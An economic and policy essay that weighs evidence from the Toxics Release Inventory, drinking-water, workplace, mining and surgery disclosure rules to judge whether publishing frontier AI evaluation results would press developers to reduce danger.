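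In April 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that let people look up polluters by zip code. The president of the chemical manufacturers' association warned members almost immediately that they would have to cut releases further. The warning is good evidence that companies felt pressure, but not of how much they cut as a result. Total releases fell 4% the following year, about twice the average rate of the previous five years but well below the pace of the early years.

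### What share prices can and cannot show

Economists have looked for stronger evidence in the stock market. If investors sold a company's shares when its pollution became public, its managers had a financial reason to clean up.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) examined the first publication of the data, in June 1989. The more pollution a firm reported, the more likely print journalists were to write about it. On the day the data came out, shareholders in the reporting firms lost an average of $4.1 million per firm, a statistically significant loss.

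Such a loss is an estimate of an "abnormal return", the difference between what a share did on a given day and what it would normally have done given the movement of the whole market. The usual formula, set out by Day, Amati and Neubert (1997) in *The Financial Impact of Environmental Events and Issues on the Forest Products Industry*, is:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

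The researcher estimates *a*, the share's usual drift, and *b*, its usual sensitivity to the market, from trading on other days.

A hypothetical company is worth $600 million. Its shares normally move 1.2% for every 1% the market moves, and on average stay flat when the market does. On the day the EPA publishes the company's pollution figures, the market rises 0.5%, so the shares should rise 0.6%. They fall 0.1% instead. The abnormal return is −0.1% − 0.6% = −0.7%, a loss of $4.2 million.

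An abnormal return of −0.7% for one company could easily be chance if its shares typically move 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market. Researchers therefore average over many firms. With 50 firms, the standard error of the average is 1.5% ÷ √50, or about 0.21%. An average abnormal return of −0.7% would then be more than three standard errors below zero, which most economists would find convincing.

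That calculation assumes that the firms' unexplained share price movements are independent. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, points out that they almost certainly are not, because the EPA publishes every firm's figures on the same day. Anything else that affects polluting industries that day, such as news about oil prices, moves many of the shares together.

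In the invented example, a correlation of only 0.2 between any two firms' unexplained movements would raise the standard error from 0.21% to about 0.70%. The same −0.7% would then be one standard error from zero and could well be noise.

Bui tested this on about 50 oil companies that reported to the TRI and a comparison group of 30 to 35 that did not. By the usual calculation, the reporting firms lost 0.7% on the day of the first release, with a standard error of 0.3%. Bui then treated each group as a single portfolio, which avoids assuming that the firms are independent. Over the years studied, the reporting portfolio had a significant abnormal return on only four of 50 days around the announcements, and two of those four returns were positive. Chance alone would produce two or three significant days. Firms whose releases had risen since the previous year did no worse than the others.

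This weakens Hamilton's finding without overturning it. Bui's sample covers one industry, and investors may already have known that refineries were dirty. But the criticism of the method applies to the all-industry studies too, so the $4.1 million loss is less certain than it looks.

Falling share prices would support premise 1 only if firms then cut their emissions. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the firms whose shares fell most when the figures came out went on to cut their emissions more than other firms in their industries. They considered this consistent with financial markets giving firms a strong incentive to change.

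Other explanations also fit the finding. Investors may have guessed which firms would soon have to spend heavily on pollution control, in which case the expected clean-up caused the fall in the share price. Many of the first year's figures were also unreliable, so some firms may have started with unusually high numbers that would have fallen anyway.

Mark Cohen himself later urged caution in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001). He still held that the register had clearly led firms to improve, but wrote that nobody fully understood how. Studies of other bad environmental news, such as oil spills and prosecutions, suggested that share prices fell by roughly the expected cost of fines and clean-up, with no sign of a further loss for damaged reputation. Releases reported to the TRI are mostly legal and bring no fine, so if investors care only about such costs,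 it is less clear why the figures should have moved share prices.

Repeated disclosure may matter more than the first disclosure. Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998) studied chemical companies over several annual disclosures. In Bui's summary, they found that a single announcement might not affect investors, but repeated ones let investors compare a firm with its own past and with its rivals. Share prices then fell significantly, particularly for firms whose relative performance had worsened.

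Chemical firms that lost value then reduced releases at their own plants, but they also sent more waste elsewhere, as did firms that had gained value. Transferred waste may go to a proper treatment plant or to a landfill in another town. A fall in a plant's own releases therefore overstates the benefit if some of the waste was just moved.

Evidence from other industries gives little support to the idea that markets reliably punish pollution. Day and colleagues studied 13 forest-products companies on the day in September 1987 when the industry announced that most paper products contained traces of dioxin. They found no significant market reaction across the industry, although much of the government's research linking pulp mills to dioxin had already leaked. Using Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) data for 15 such companies from 1989 to 1994, they also found that the heavier polluters earned more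 operating cash in the short term relative to their sales and assets, which gave managers focused only on the next few years' earnings a reason not to clean up.

### Whether the neighbours noticed

The law's sponsors talked more about residents than about shareholders. If people learned that a plant was dirtier than they had thought, they might demand changes or pay less for houses nearby. House prices are therefore one way to check whether people noticed the disclosures.

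In *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, Bui and Mayer (2002) tracked house prices in Massachusetts from 1987 to 1992, using repeat sales of the same houses within each zip code. Neither the first published release figures nor later reductions in releases had a significant effect on prices. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a price rise of more than 0.5%, even where releases fell by an unusually large amount. Releases also fell no more in communities whose characteristics should have made them better at organising against a polluter.

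In *Information Regulation*, Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari (2003) took all 40,863 ordinary home sales in five counties in and around Philadelphia in the year before and the year after the first release of the data, and added up the air pollution in quarter-mile rings around each house. Prices fell after publication, but only in response to plants at an intermediate distance, which suggests that buyers had underestimated the risk from those plants. Buyers did not seem to revise their views of plants more than a mile away, or of plants right next door, perhaps because they already knew about the ones next door.

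A local effect of this kind could disappear in averages for whole zip codes, so the two studies need not conflict. Neither study gives premise 1 much support. Bui and Mayer observe that a manufacturer may not care if nearby houses lose value, and may even gain because land for expansion becomes cheaper. Publicity has to affect the company in some other way, such as through protests, permit hearings or politics.

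There is some evidence that publication led factories to cut their releases. Kraft, Abel and Stephan, in a paper included in the EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), analysed 11,353 plants from 1991 to 1997. Conservation group membership in a state was the best predictor of how many plants there cut their releases relative to how many increased them. Members may have used the register to put pressure on companies. They may also have voted for politicians who passed stricter pollution laws, which would have reduced releases whether or not anyone read the figures.

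### Regulation as the rival cause

Stricter pollution laws are the main competing explanation for the decline, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the register. Nobody kept a systematic record of toxic releases before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. The reporting duty also began for manufacturers nationwide at the same time, so researchers have no obvious comparison group of similar factories that did not have to publish.

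Bui avoided part of this problem by studying refineries closely. Refineries did become cleaner, cutting their toxic releases while producing more fuel. They also used more of the main toxic ingredients but released less of them. They had little scope to swap listed chemicals for unlisted ones, because nine tenths of what goes into a refinery is crude oil.

Differences between refineries suggest why. Some counties had failed to meet national standards for ordinary air pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, and plants there faced much stricter rules. They did not target the chemicals on the register, but refineries in those counties released about 2.6 fewer pounds of toxic chemicals a year per barrel of daily capacity, against an average of 8.7 pounds. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution also released less toxic air pollution. The same equipment and procedures apparently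 reduced both.

State policy made an even larger difference. By 2004 about 35 states had added to the federal register. Bui compared states that relied on the register alone, states that added further reporting, technical advice or education, and states that set a numerical goal for reducing toxic releases statewide. After a state adopted a goal, its refineries released between 10 and 14 fewer pounds per barrel of capacity than others. That difference is larger than the national average, which is possible because refineries in those states had started out much dirtier, at about 53 pounds. Bui's main comparison allows for the different starting points.

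More disclosure without a goal had no measurable effect on refineries. Those in states that added only reporting and advice were no cleaner than those in states with the federal register alone. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that publicity reduces pollution.

Bui concludes that the register probably worked through state governments, which used the published figures to set stricter policies. If so, the register had some effect, but not because companies responded to the publicity itself.

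*Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment* (Bui and Helgeson, 2007) reports that toxic releases from makers of printed circuit boards also fell, by more than 96% between 1988 and 2003, and from 0.03 to 0.004 pounds per board. Part of the drop came from the dirtiest plants closing, for reasons that remain unclear, and air and water regulations also contributed. Reductions were again larger in states with numerical goals, even though those states generally had no penalty for missing them.

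The paper suggests that firms expected binding rules to follow if they ignored the goals. It attributes a significant part of the reduction to the TRI, directly or indirectly, but also states that no direct evidence shows the TRI caused the cuts. If the paper is right about the threat of regulation, publicity was effective because officials with the power to regulate were also reading the figures.

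In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, an EPA-funded project at Harvard, Stavins and Miller report mixed results. Chlorine plants that had to file with the Toxics Release Inventory were no more likely than others to adopt cleaner technology, and those with old technology were no more likely to close. Regulation indirectly hastened the closure of the dirtier plants by reducing demand for chlorine.

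The same project compared more than 31,000 manufacturing plants. Fourteen states required plants to write detailed pollution-prevention plans and file public progress reports. Plants under these laws reduced their toxic releases by 30% more than plants elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence that a law of this type can work, since it compares plants with and without the requirement. But the laws combined planning with publication, so the study does not show how much each contributed. A manager who has to write a plan may discover cheap improvements even if no outsider reads it.

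Two points count in favour of the register. First, the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 required new controls on toxic air pollution, but the EPA did not publish its first list of the industries it would regulate until July 1992. Most of the early decline in releases had probably happened by then, although some firms may have been acting ahead of the rules. Second, *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* estimates that refineries, drug makers and wood-furniture plants made little or no additional reduction in response to the EPA's air-toxics standards. Bui credits different rules, but the finding is a reason not to assume that regulation explains any decline that publicity does not.

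The register also helped to produce the regulation. According to Graham and Miller, people had expected releases of millions of pounds, and the shock of seeing billions gave momentum to the 1990 amendments. Publication therefore deserves some of the credit for the changes that regulation brought about in factories.

### Cuts on paper

All of these studies depend on figures the factories supplied themselves. A company that wants to look cleaner can cut its releases or change how it counts them.

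Graham and Miller call the second option a "paper change". For example, a plant that reports some of its waste as recycled on site can reclassify the recycling as part of production. It then no longer has to report that waste, although nothing in the factory has changed. Paper changes can also make a plant look worse. In 1994 pulp and paper mills adopted a new method for estimating methanol emissions, and their reported emissions rose, in some cases tenfold.

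For *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998), Natan and Miller telephoned plants about their figures to find out how common this was. Later authors cite the survey for seemingly opposite conclusions. Graham and Miller, one of whom had worked on the survey, report that paper changes accounted for half of the reductions between 1991 and 1994. Currie and Schmieder report that changes in operations and production explained over 90% of the reductions.

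The two accounts seem to measure different quantities. The one-half figure refers to all the toxic waste that plants generated, most of which they recycle or treat. The 90% figure refers to releases, the much smaller part that reaches the environment, as does the well-known 40% figure. If so, most of the decline in releases was real. But that decline includes reductions at plants that polluted less because they produced less, which should not be counted as a success for disclosure.

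*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors. The monitors did not always show the large reductions that firms had reported.

They also applied Benford's law, which says that in many natural sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. People who make up or guess figures tend not to reproduce this pattern. The monitors' readings followed the expected kind of pattern, but the plants' reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that plants were not reporting those two chemicals accurately. Both were heavily regulated, so plants may have had more to fear from a high number than bad publicity. The problem may not have been permanent, at least for lead, according to *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions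 Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014).

A plant's releases of a chemical can also legally disappear from the figures if its use of that chemical falls slightly below the reporting threshold. In an example from Stavins and Miller, a plant releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals in one year. The next year it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has dropped below the threshold. The register shows a fall from 1,000 pounds to 495. If the plant still releases 500 pounds of the second chemical, the true total is 995 pounds. If that release has declined by the typical 5%, the total is 970.

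Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, measured the effect of reporting thresholds in Massachusetts, where a state law also makes plants report how much of each chemical they use. Up to 40% of the state's reported decline in releases may have come from plants dropping below the thresholds. Sorting plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest put up to 45% of them in the wrong group, so anyone who used the register to decide which local factory to complain about had a good chance of being misled.

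The 40% is an upper limit because it assumes that a plant keeps releasing the unreported chemical at its old level indefinitely. Nobody has shown that the same share applies elsewhere. If it did, the national fall of 46% would shrink to about 28%, which would still be large.

Changes in the official reporting rules can lower the reported total, just as changes by plants can. The EPA announced a small fall in releases for 2004, but OMB Watch's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions* attributed it mainly to new reporting standards for mining. Without them, the total would have risen slightly.

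Public health records provide independent evidence for the opposite conclusion. Currie and Schmieder matched the register to birth and death records in the larger US counties, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national trends. When a county's reported releases fell, infant health there tended to improve. Average reported air releases of toluene, a common solvent, fell from about 340 pounds per square mile to 75 over the period. Currie and Schmieder estimate that this drop accounted for 3.2% of the fall in infant mortality in those counties, or about 220 fewer deaths in 2000.

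Two further comparisons make coincidence less likely. Chemicals thought to harm fetal or child development had much larger effects than other chemicals, and leaks near the ground had larger effects than smoke from tall stacks, which travels further from the plant. Reductions that existed only on paper would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Some of the figures were wrong, but a good part of the improvement was real and could be detected in infant mortality.

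### How much of premise 1 survives

American factories released less after 1988, although the true reduction was probably smaller than the published one. The doubtful part of premise 1 is its claim that publication caused the decline. Publication probably caused some of it, given the testimony of executives, the timing of the early cuts and the effect of the first totals on Congress, but no study gives a credible figure for how much. The evidence that investors forced the change is weaker than its reputation, and most house buyers seem to have taken little notice.

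*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law-review article covering the TRI and several other programmes, argues that environmental disclosure laws mostly fail to change behaviour, and that those relying on legal mechanisms show more promise than those relying on persuasion or markets. This may be too harsh on the TRI, since regulation alone does not easily explain its early years. But it fits Bui's finding that extra reporting had no measurable effect on refineries, while state goals had a large one.

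A more defensible version of premise 1 is that publication led firms to pollute somewhat less, mostly where governments could act on the figures or credibly threaten to. This version gives less support to publishing AI results and relying on customers and investors to respond. It fits better with publishing results alongside a regulator that can act on them.

It also makes premise 2 harder to defend. If state officials brought about much of the reduction in releases, they might have been able to do so with figures that only they could see. Managers might also have cut releases without publication. Graham and Miller point out that the law made executives add up the releases from all their plants, often for the first time, and a confidential form would have required the same sums. But companies could not have used confidential forms to compare themselves with their rivals, and the public would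 not have learned that industry was putting 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air, compared with Waxman's disputed estimate of 80 million.

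## What publication added where an agency already knew

Premise 2 is that publication reduced pollution more than a confidential report to an agency would have. The Toxics Release Inventory cannot settle this, because nobody kept such a record before 1987, and the register then gave officials, residents and rival firms the figures at about the same time. Its history therefore only allows a comparison between publication and a period when nobody had the figures. A developer that opposes publishing its evaluation results can accept every claimed benefit of the register and still argue that reporting confidentially to an agency would have worked just as well.

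In a fairer test, an agency already has the information, and what changes is who else sees it. Studies of drinking water, workplace safety and mining come close. A study of heart surgery is less comparable but provides the strongest evidence that publication can do harm.

| Field | What officials already had | Who else learned, and what they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | Suppliers' reports of violations | Customers, who could complain but not change supplier |
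| Workplaces | Inspection findings and fines | Local workers, who could demand safer conditions or leave |
| Mines | Safety records, already public elsewhere | Investors, who could sell their shares |
| Heart surgery | Cruder federal figures on hospital outcomes | Patients, doctors and insurers, who could choose another hospital |

### Water suppliers

In 1996 Congress required community water suppliers to tell their customers every year about any violations of drinking-water standards. The suppliers had already been reporting violations to regulators for years. Under the new rule, suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the annual report, while those with 501 to 9,999 only had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. The smallest suppliers had to provide it only on request.

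*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) covers 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger suppliers, which had to mail their reports, reduced their total violations by 30 to 44%. The Transparency Policy Project reports that severe health violations fell by 40 to 57%.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) extended the work to 46,900 suppliers nationwide in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* and found more mixed results. They matched suppliers that had to publish with similar ones that did not, and compared how each group's health-related violations changed after 1998. Violations per supplier per year fell by 0.023 among those that had to publish and rose by about 0.016 among the others. The difference of 0.039, or one fewer violation a year for every 26 suppliers, is a third of the publishing group's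 average of 0.119. It lasted until the data ended in 2001.

The Massachusetts result was based on mailing the report, but mailing had no clear additional effect nationally. It made no significant difference when the researchers matched suppliers around the 10,000-customer threshold, though it did in a second comparison that pooled all the thresholds. The effect of publishing was also undetectable in one check that excluded suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, so these larger suppliers may account for much of the improvement.

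Stricter enforcement is an unlikely explanation. The comparison removes anything that changed for all of a state's suppliers in the same year, so enforcement could explain the result only if officials got tougher just with suppliers above the threshold. But the researchers did not measure enforcement directly.

Why suppliers responded is less clear. Customers could not switch suppliers, and drinking accounts for perhaps 3% of household water use. The effect did not vary consistently with local income, education or voting, as it probably would have if customers had applied political pressure. Baker and colleagues conclude that operators most likely learned to run their systems better. If so, they might have learned the same lessons from a confidential exercise, and the study would give premise 2 little support.

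That conclusion may go too far. The suppliers already knew about their violations, so having to tell customers must somehow have made them act. Managers may dread announcing a violation as much in poor towns as in rich ones, so the lack of local differences does not rule out embarrassment. The researchers had only county averages for income and politics, which describe a small supplier's customers poorly.

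Some of the improvement may also have come from how suppliers sampled their water, not from cleaner water. Earlier work in Massachusetts had found suppliers timing or choosing their samples strategically to avoid detecting violations, and nobody could check for this nationally without going through paper files. Suppliers could also have killed more germs by adding more disinfectant, which creates by-products that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues found no rise in by-product violations, although these were rare to begin with.

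### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The closest thing to an experiment on premise 2 comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA knew as much about a factory it had fined $39,000 as about one it had fined $41,000, but only the second was likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA did not disclose the threshold, so employers had little chance to aim for fines just below it.

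Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to measure how publicity about one workplace affected violations at others. Johnson's 2017 working paper of the same title gives the calculation for workplaces in the same industry within 5 km of the fined one. Those near a site fined just above the threshold later had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than those near a site fined just below it. But crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, because offices applied the rule unevenly. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the estimated effect of a press release, which is about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a fall of 73% from an average of 2.36.

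Several checks support the result. The effect disappeared when Johnson repeated the analysis with made-up thresholds. Two regions had used the $40,000 rule for years before 2009, and in those years only their workplaces responded to it. Inspections triggered by serious accidents also fell by almost half near the publicised sites, which suggests that workplaces became safer, not just better at passing inspections. That estimate is less certain because such accidents are rare.

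Earlier research had found that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected site by 28 to 48%. News of a neighbour's fine therefore seems to have reduced a workplace's violations more than inspecting it would have. Johnson's working paper equated one press release with at least 40 inspections, and the published article raised the figure to 210. Much of the increase probably comes from counting more workplaces. Johnson's 2022 slides include workplaces up to 50 km away, which improved 75% as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each one. The exact number is somewhat uncertain because it is scaled up from an effect that Johnson had to infer from an unevenly applied rule.

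OSHA did not send more planned inspections to the areas around publicised sites, but Heese and Leonelli (2025) found that it did carry out more inspections in response to employees' tips. Their paper, *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, examined 554 press releases issued between 2003 and 2023. In the six months after a release, employees in the same county and industry sent OSHA about 15% more tips about unsafe conditions. Inspections prompted by tips rose by 14%, and the violations and penalties that OSHA recorded rose by 21%. The releases produced about 400 extra tips and 172 extra inspections in total.

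Johnson found fewer violations after a press release, while Heese and Leonelli found more. Both results can be right because Johnson measured violations per inspection, and Heese and Leonelli counted all the violations found in an area, including those from the extra inspections. Both studies found fewer injuries.

Part of the benefit, then, came from the new information that publicity brought to OSHA. The agency knew a lot about the workplace it had fined but very little about nearby workplaces. In 2016 federal and state inspectors visited fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they were responsible for. A confidential file on the fined workplace would not have prompted employees at nearby ones to call OSHA. In AI, the equivalent would be staff at one developer reporting a problem to an agency after a published finding described the same problem at another developer.

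The publicity worked mainly where workers could use it. Johnson's working paper found no improvement in areas with weak unions, though in areas with strong unions even non-union workplaces improved. Heese and Leonelli found that the extra tips came mostly from states with high union membership, and that there was no significant increase when news outlets ignored the release. The American Economic Association, in an article on Johnson's research, warns that the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken the policy.

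The increase in tips was gone after about six months, while the improvement in compliance was still detectable up to three years later.

These press releases differed from ordinary disclosure because they announced punishment. Only about 1% of inspections led to fines above the threshold, and a manager who read about such a fine may have learned just that OSHA was serious. Johnson tested a version of this explanation, in which managers learned which rules OSHA cared about. That should have led them to fix mostly the kinds of violation described in the release, but they improved at least as much on other kinds. Publicised workplaces also seemed to improve more than workplaces with nearly identical fines and no publicity, although few of them had later inspections to compare.

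Publicity can also be unfair to the firm. The Cato Institute objects to the emotional language of OSHA's releases and gives an example in which 20 of the 42 inspections OSHA mentioned had led to no citation. A confidential report would have spared the employer the bad press and still let the agency pursue the violations it had found.

### Mine safety in financial reports

Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners had to include the records with mines whose owners did not. Safety citations and injuries each fell by about 11% at the mines subject to the requirement, relative to the other mines, and there were signs that productivity fell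 too.

Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that a draft of the study covered 151 registered owners and measured citations per hour of inspection. Using an hourly rate keeps changes in the amount of inspection from distorting the count, but it does not show whether the safety agency's enforcement changed in other ways.

Publication brought the safety records to a new audience, investors. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39% when it disclosed an order to deal with imminent danger, or $2.3 million for a company worth $600 million. Senior managers may also have studied the safety records more closely once they had to include them in a financial report, but a confidential filing might have had the same effect.

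The study shows that people can overlook public information until it appears somewhere they already look. It cannot show what happens when secret information becomes public, because the records were already public. People may overlook AI disclosures in the same way. A developer that mentions a worrying result deep in a long model report has disclosed it, but might feel more pressure if it also had to tell investors.

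### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Early studies of these "report cards" in New York found a large drop in deaths among bypass patients.

The early studies looked only at patients who had bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) also followed elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons can turn down bypass candidates, but hospitals have little control over who has a heart attack nearby. The paper compared the two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994.

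After the report cards, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to those elsewhere. The researchers measured illness by patients' hospital costs and days in hospital in the year before surgery, and both fell by about 4 to 5%. Heart-attack patients as a whole showed no such decline. More of them had bypasses, but the whole increase was among the healthier ones.

The sicker patients did worse. The share readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points (the average for all heart-attack patients was 9.4%), and they had more repeat heart attacks. One version of the analysis found more deaths among them, but another did not. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

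A surgeon can lower their published death rate by turning away the sickest patients, even when this leads to more deaths. Suppose 100 people are candidates for surgery. Of these, 80 are fairly healthy and have a 1% risk of dying with surgery. The other 20 are very sick, with a 10% risk with surgery and a 20% risk without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 2.8 people die on average, and the published death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sickest, the published rate falls to 1%, but an average of four of those 20 die without surgery, which raises total deaths to 4.8.

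The states adjusted their figures for how ill each patient was, but a surgeon examining a patient can see signs of risk that the database doesn't record. Surgeons also had reason to avoid risky cases even if the adjustment was right on average, because a few unlucky deaths could put them at the bottom of a published list.

Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards left patients worse off, at least at first, but did not reject publication in general. Very ill heart-attack patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which suggests that the figures helped match patients with suitable care. The data covered at most the first four years, which was too short for bad surgeons to leave the field or for others to improve much. Publishing outcomes for everyone with an illness, instead of everyone who had an operation, would make it harder for surgeons to improve their figures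 by turning patients away.

The study does not test confidential reporting, because it compares the new report cards with cruder ones or none. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog post interpreting two studies, concludes that report cards affect both quality and patient selection only when they are public. The evidence is thin, but the conclusion makes sense, because publication pressures people to improve their scores, and some will do so by changing what goes into them.

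AI developers can do something similar by using weaker elicitation, which produces a more reassuring score without changing the model. Confidential reporting removes this incentive only if the score has no consequences for the developer. If an agency could block a release because of a high score, developers would have the same reason to test less hard.

### When publicity adds to what an agency can do

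The OSHA evidence is the best reason to accept premise 2, at least in a limited form. Publicity changed behaviour even though the agency had the same information about sites just above and just below the threshold. The water study supports the premise less clearly, and the mining study shows that more prominent publication can have its own effect.

Publicity is likely to add most when an agency has little capacity to inspect for itself. The extra tips in Heese and Leonelli's study came mainly from counties far from an OSHA office, where inspectors visited less often. Publicity would add much less to the work of an agency that tested every frontier model thoroughly and could stop a release than to that of California's Office of Emergency Services, which has to rely on developers' summaries.

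But in all three safety cases, the law had already set a standard for clean water or a safe workplace, and a regulator could enforce it, so a violation had a clear meaning for customers, workers and investors. Frontier developers mostly set their own danger thresholds, so a reader who learns that a model has crossed one may not know how worried to be. These studies give little guidance on how well publicity works without an outside standard.

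These cases suggest that publication can work without much detail. Water customers learned which standards their supplier had broken, and newspaper readers learned what inspectors had found and how large the fine was. Neither group needed the inspectors' full files. For AI, this favours publishing at least the conclusion of an evaluation, which is usually the part least useful to an attacker. The surgeons' case is a reason to be careful about publishing only the conclusion, because a reader who sees only the result cannot tell whether the developer made the model safer or the test easier. Someone outside the company has to be able to check the method, though that person could be an official or an auditor bound to secrecy.

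## Whether publicity presses AI developers in the same way

Toluene releases can be compared between factories because a pound of toluene is the same everywhere. Some plants misreported their releases, but everyone agreed on what to count, so newspapers could rank the polluters and managers knew how to get off the list. Premise 3 requires a similar figure for AI, one that people can compare between companies and whose improvement means less danger. Premise 4 requires that people who see a bad figure can penalize the developer. The capability scores that developers publish fit premise 3 poorly, though safeguard failures and incidents fit it better. Premise 4 holds for some audiences much more than for others.

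### Scores that developers set for themselves

Developers run most of the evaluations they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public model reports to whoever carried them out, and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped to test.

A developer that runs its own test chooses the tasks, how hard to push the model and which score counts as dangerous. How hard it pushes can be enough to decide the result. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of hacking task 10% of the time, and the danger threshold is a 50% success rate. A developer that gives the model one try at each task reports 10%. A developer that gives it ten tries, and counts a task as solved if any of them works, reports about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the tries are independent). Only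 the second developer's model would appear on a list of dangerous models, even though the two are identical.

The format of the questions can matter as much. OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model used a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests whether models can find faults in laboratory protocols. o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%. The test's maker, SecureBio, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a gain that anyone relying on the published figure would have missed. OpenAI could not have followed the recommendation, which came out after its report, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the easier version may simply have reached its ceiling.

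Readers also need to know which version of the model a score describes. Bowen and colleagues reviewed the leading companies' reports in 2025 and found that few gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI's report on o1 gave both. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded model and mentioned more frequent refusals without giving a rate. Customers could retrain that model in ways that easily removed its safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without explaining how often it still refused, and Meta tested models "without guardrails" that still refused some requests. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators could not supply the missing results, because they mostly tested the safeguarded versions.

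These gaps make a fair ranking impossible. If one company reports its score with safeguards on and another with safeguards off, the second looks more dangerous because it ran the more demanding test. Bowen and colleagues want standard definitions and a legal duty to disclose both results to approved government bodies. They ask companies to tell the public at least whether a model crossed each threshold. A regulator could then compare models properly even if the public saw only that information.

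### What three model reports left out

Good reporting can make up for some of the differences between tests. McCaslin and colleagues consulted governments, companies, academics and civil society, and in 2025 proposed STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to know about a chemical or biological benchmark. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied it to three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so their scores measure how much readers could learn from them rather than compliance with a standard.

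At least one of the three reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single report came close to meeting all 16. OpenAI's met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and only 8 of 22 for another. Google's never met more than 5 of 19. Even when two companies used versions of the same test, one gave the margin of error but not the human experts' scores, while the other gave the experts' scores but not the margin of error.

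None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of how testers had elicited the model's best performance, or a concrete result that would have overturned the company's conclusion. Anthropic's report, for example, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. A company that fears published questions will end up in training data could still publish one sample, since it would reveal little.

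The most serious gap is the lack of explanation for how results support conclusions. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), the writer Zach Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often reported that a model did well on biology and cybersecurity evaluations, then concluded without explanation that it was not too dangerous. A company might have sound reasons that it could not publish, but readers can't tell whether a score is good or bad unless they know which result would have worried the company.

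Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the models were improving but not that this one had reached about the level of a human expert, a common danger threshold. The STREAM reviewers added human experts' scores to the chart. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of them.

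### When a high score is good news for the company

An AI developer that reports a high score for a dangerous ability is often describing what it sells, whereas a factory gains nothing by telling customers how much solvent it spilled. A model that can repair a failed virology protocol can probably repair other laboratory protocols, and a drug company would pay for that. A model that can break into well-defended networks can find weaknesses for their owners to fix. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in its Astra model, it gave the public a useful warning. It also told security companies that the model was exceptionally strong, and gave rivals some idea of how far ahead OpenAI was.

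The warning may have been sincere. But a developer can lower a capability score only by making a less useful model or by testing less hard. Unlike embarrassment over a factory's pollution figure, embarrassment over that score therefore mostly does not push a company towards something most people want.

A capability score is more like the amount of a toxic chemical a plant uses than the amount it releases. Refineries became cleaner while using more toxic ingredients, and the AI equivalent is a very capable model whose safeguards work. A ranking by capability would put the most useful models at the top and show almost nothing about which companies handled them carefully.

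Publicity could also reward developers for weak elicitation, as report cards rewarded surgeons for turning away the sickest patients. Outsiders would have trouble proving that a developer had tested badly on purpose, since a rushed team would produce the same result.

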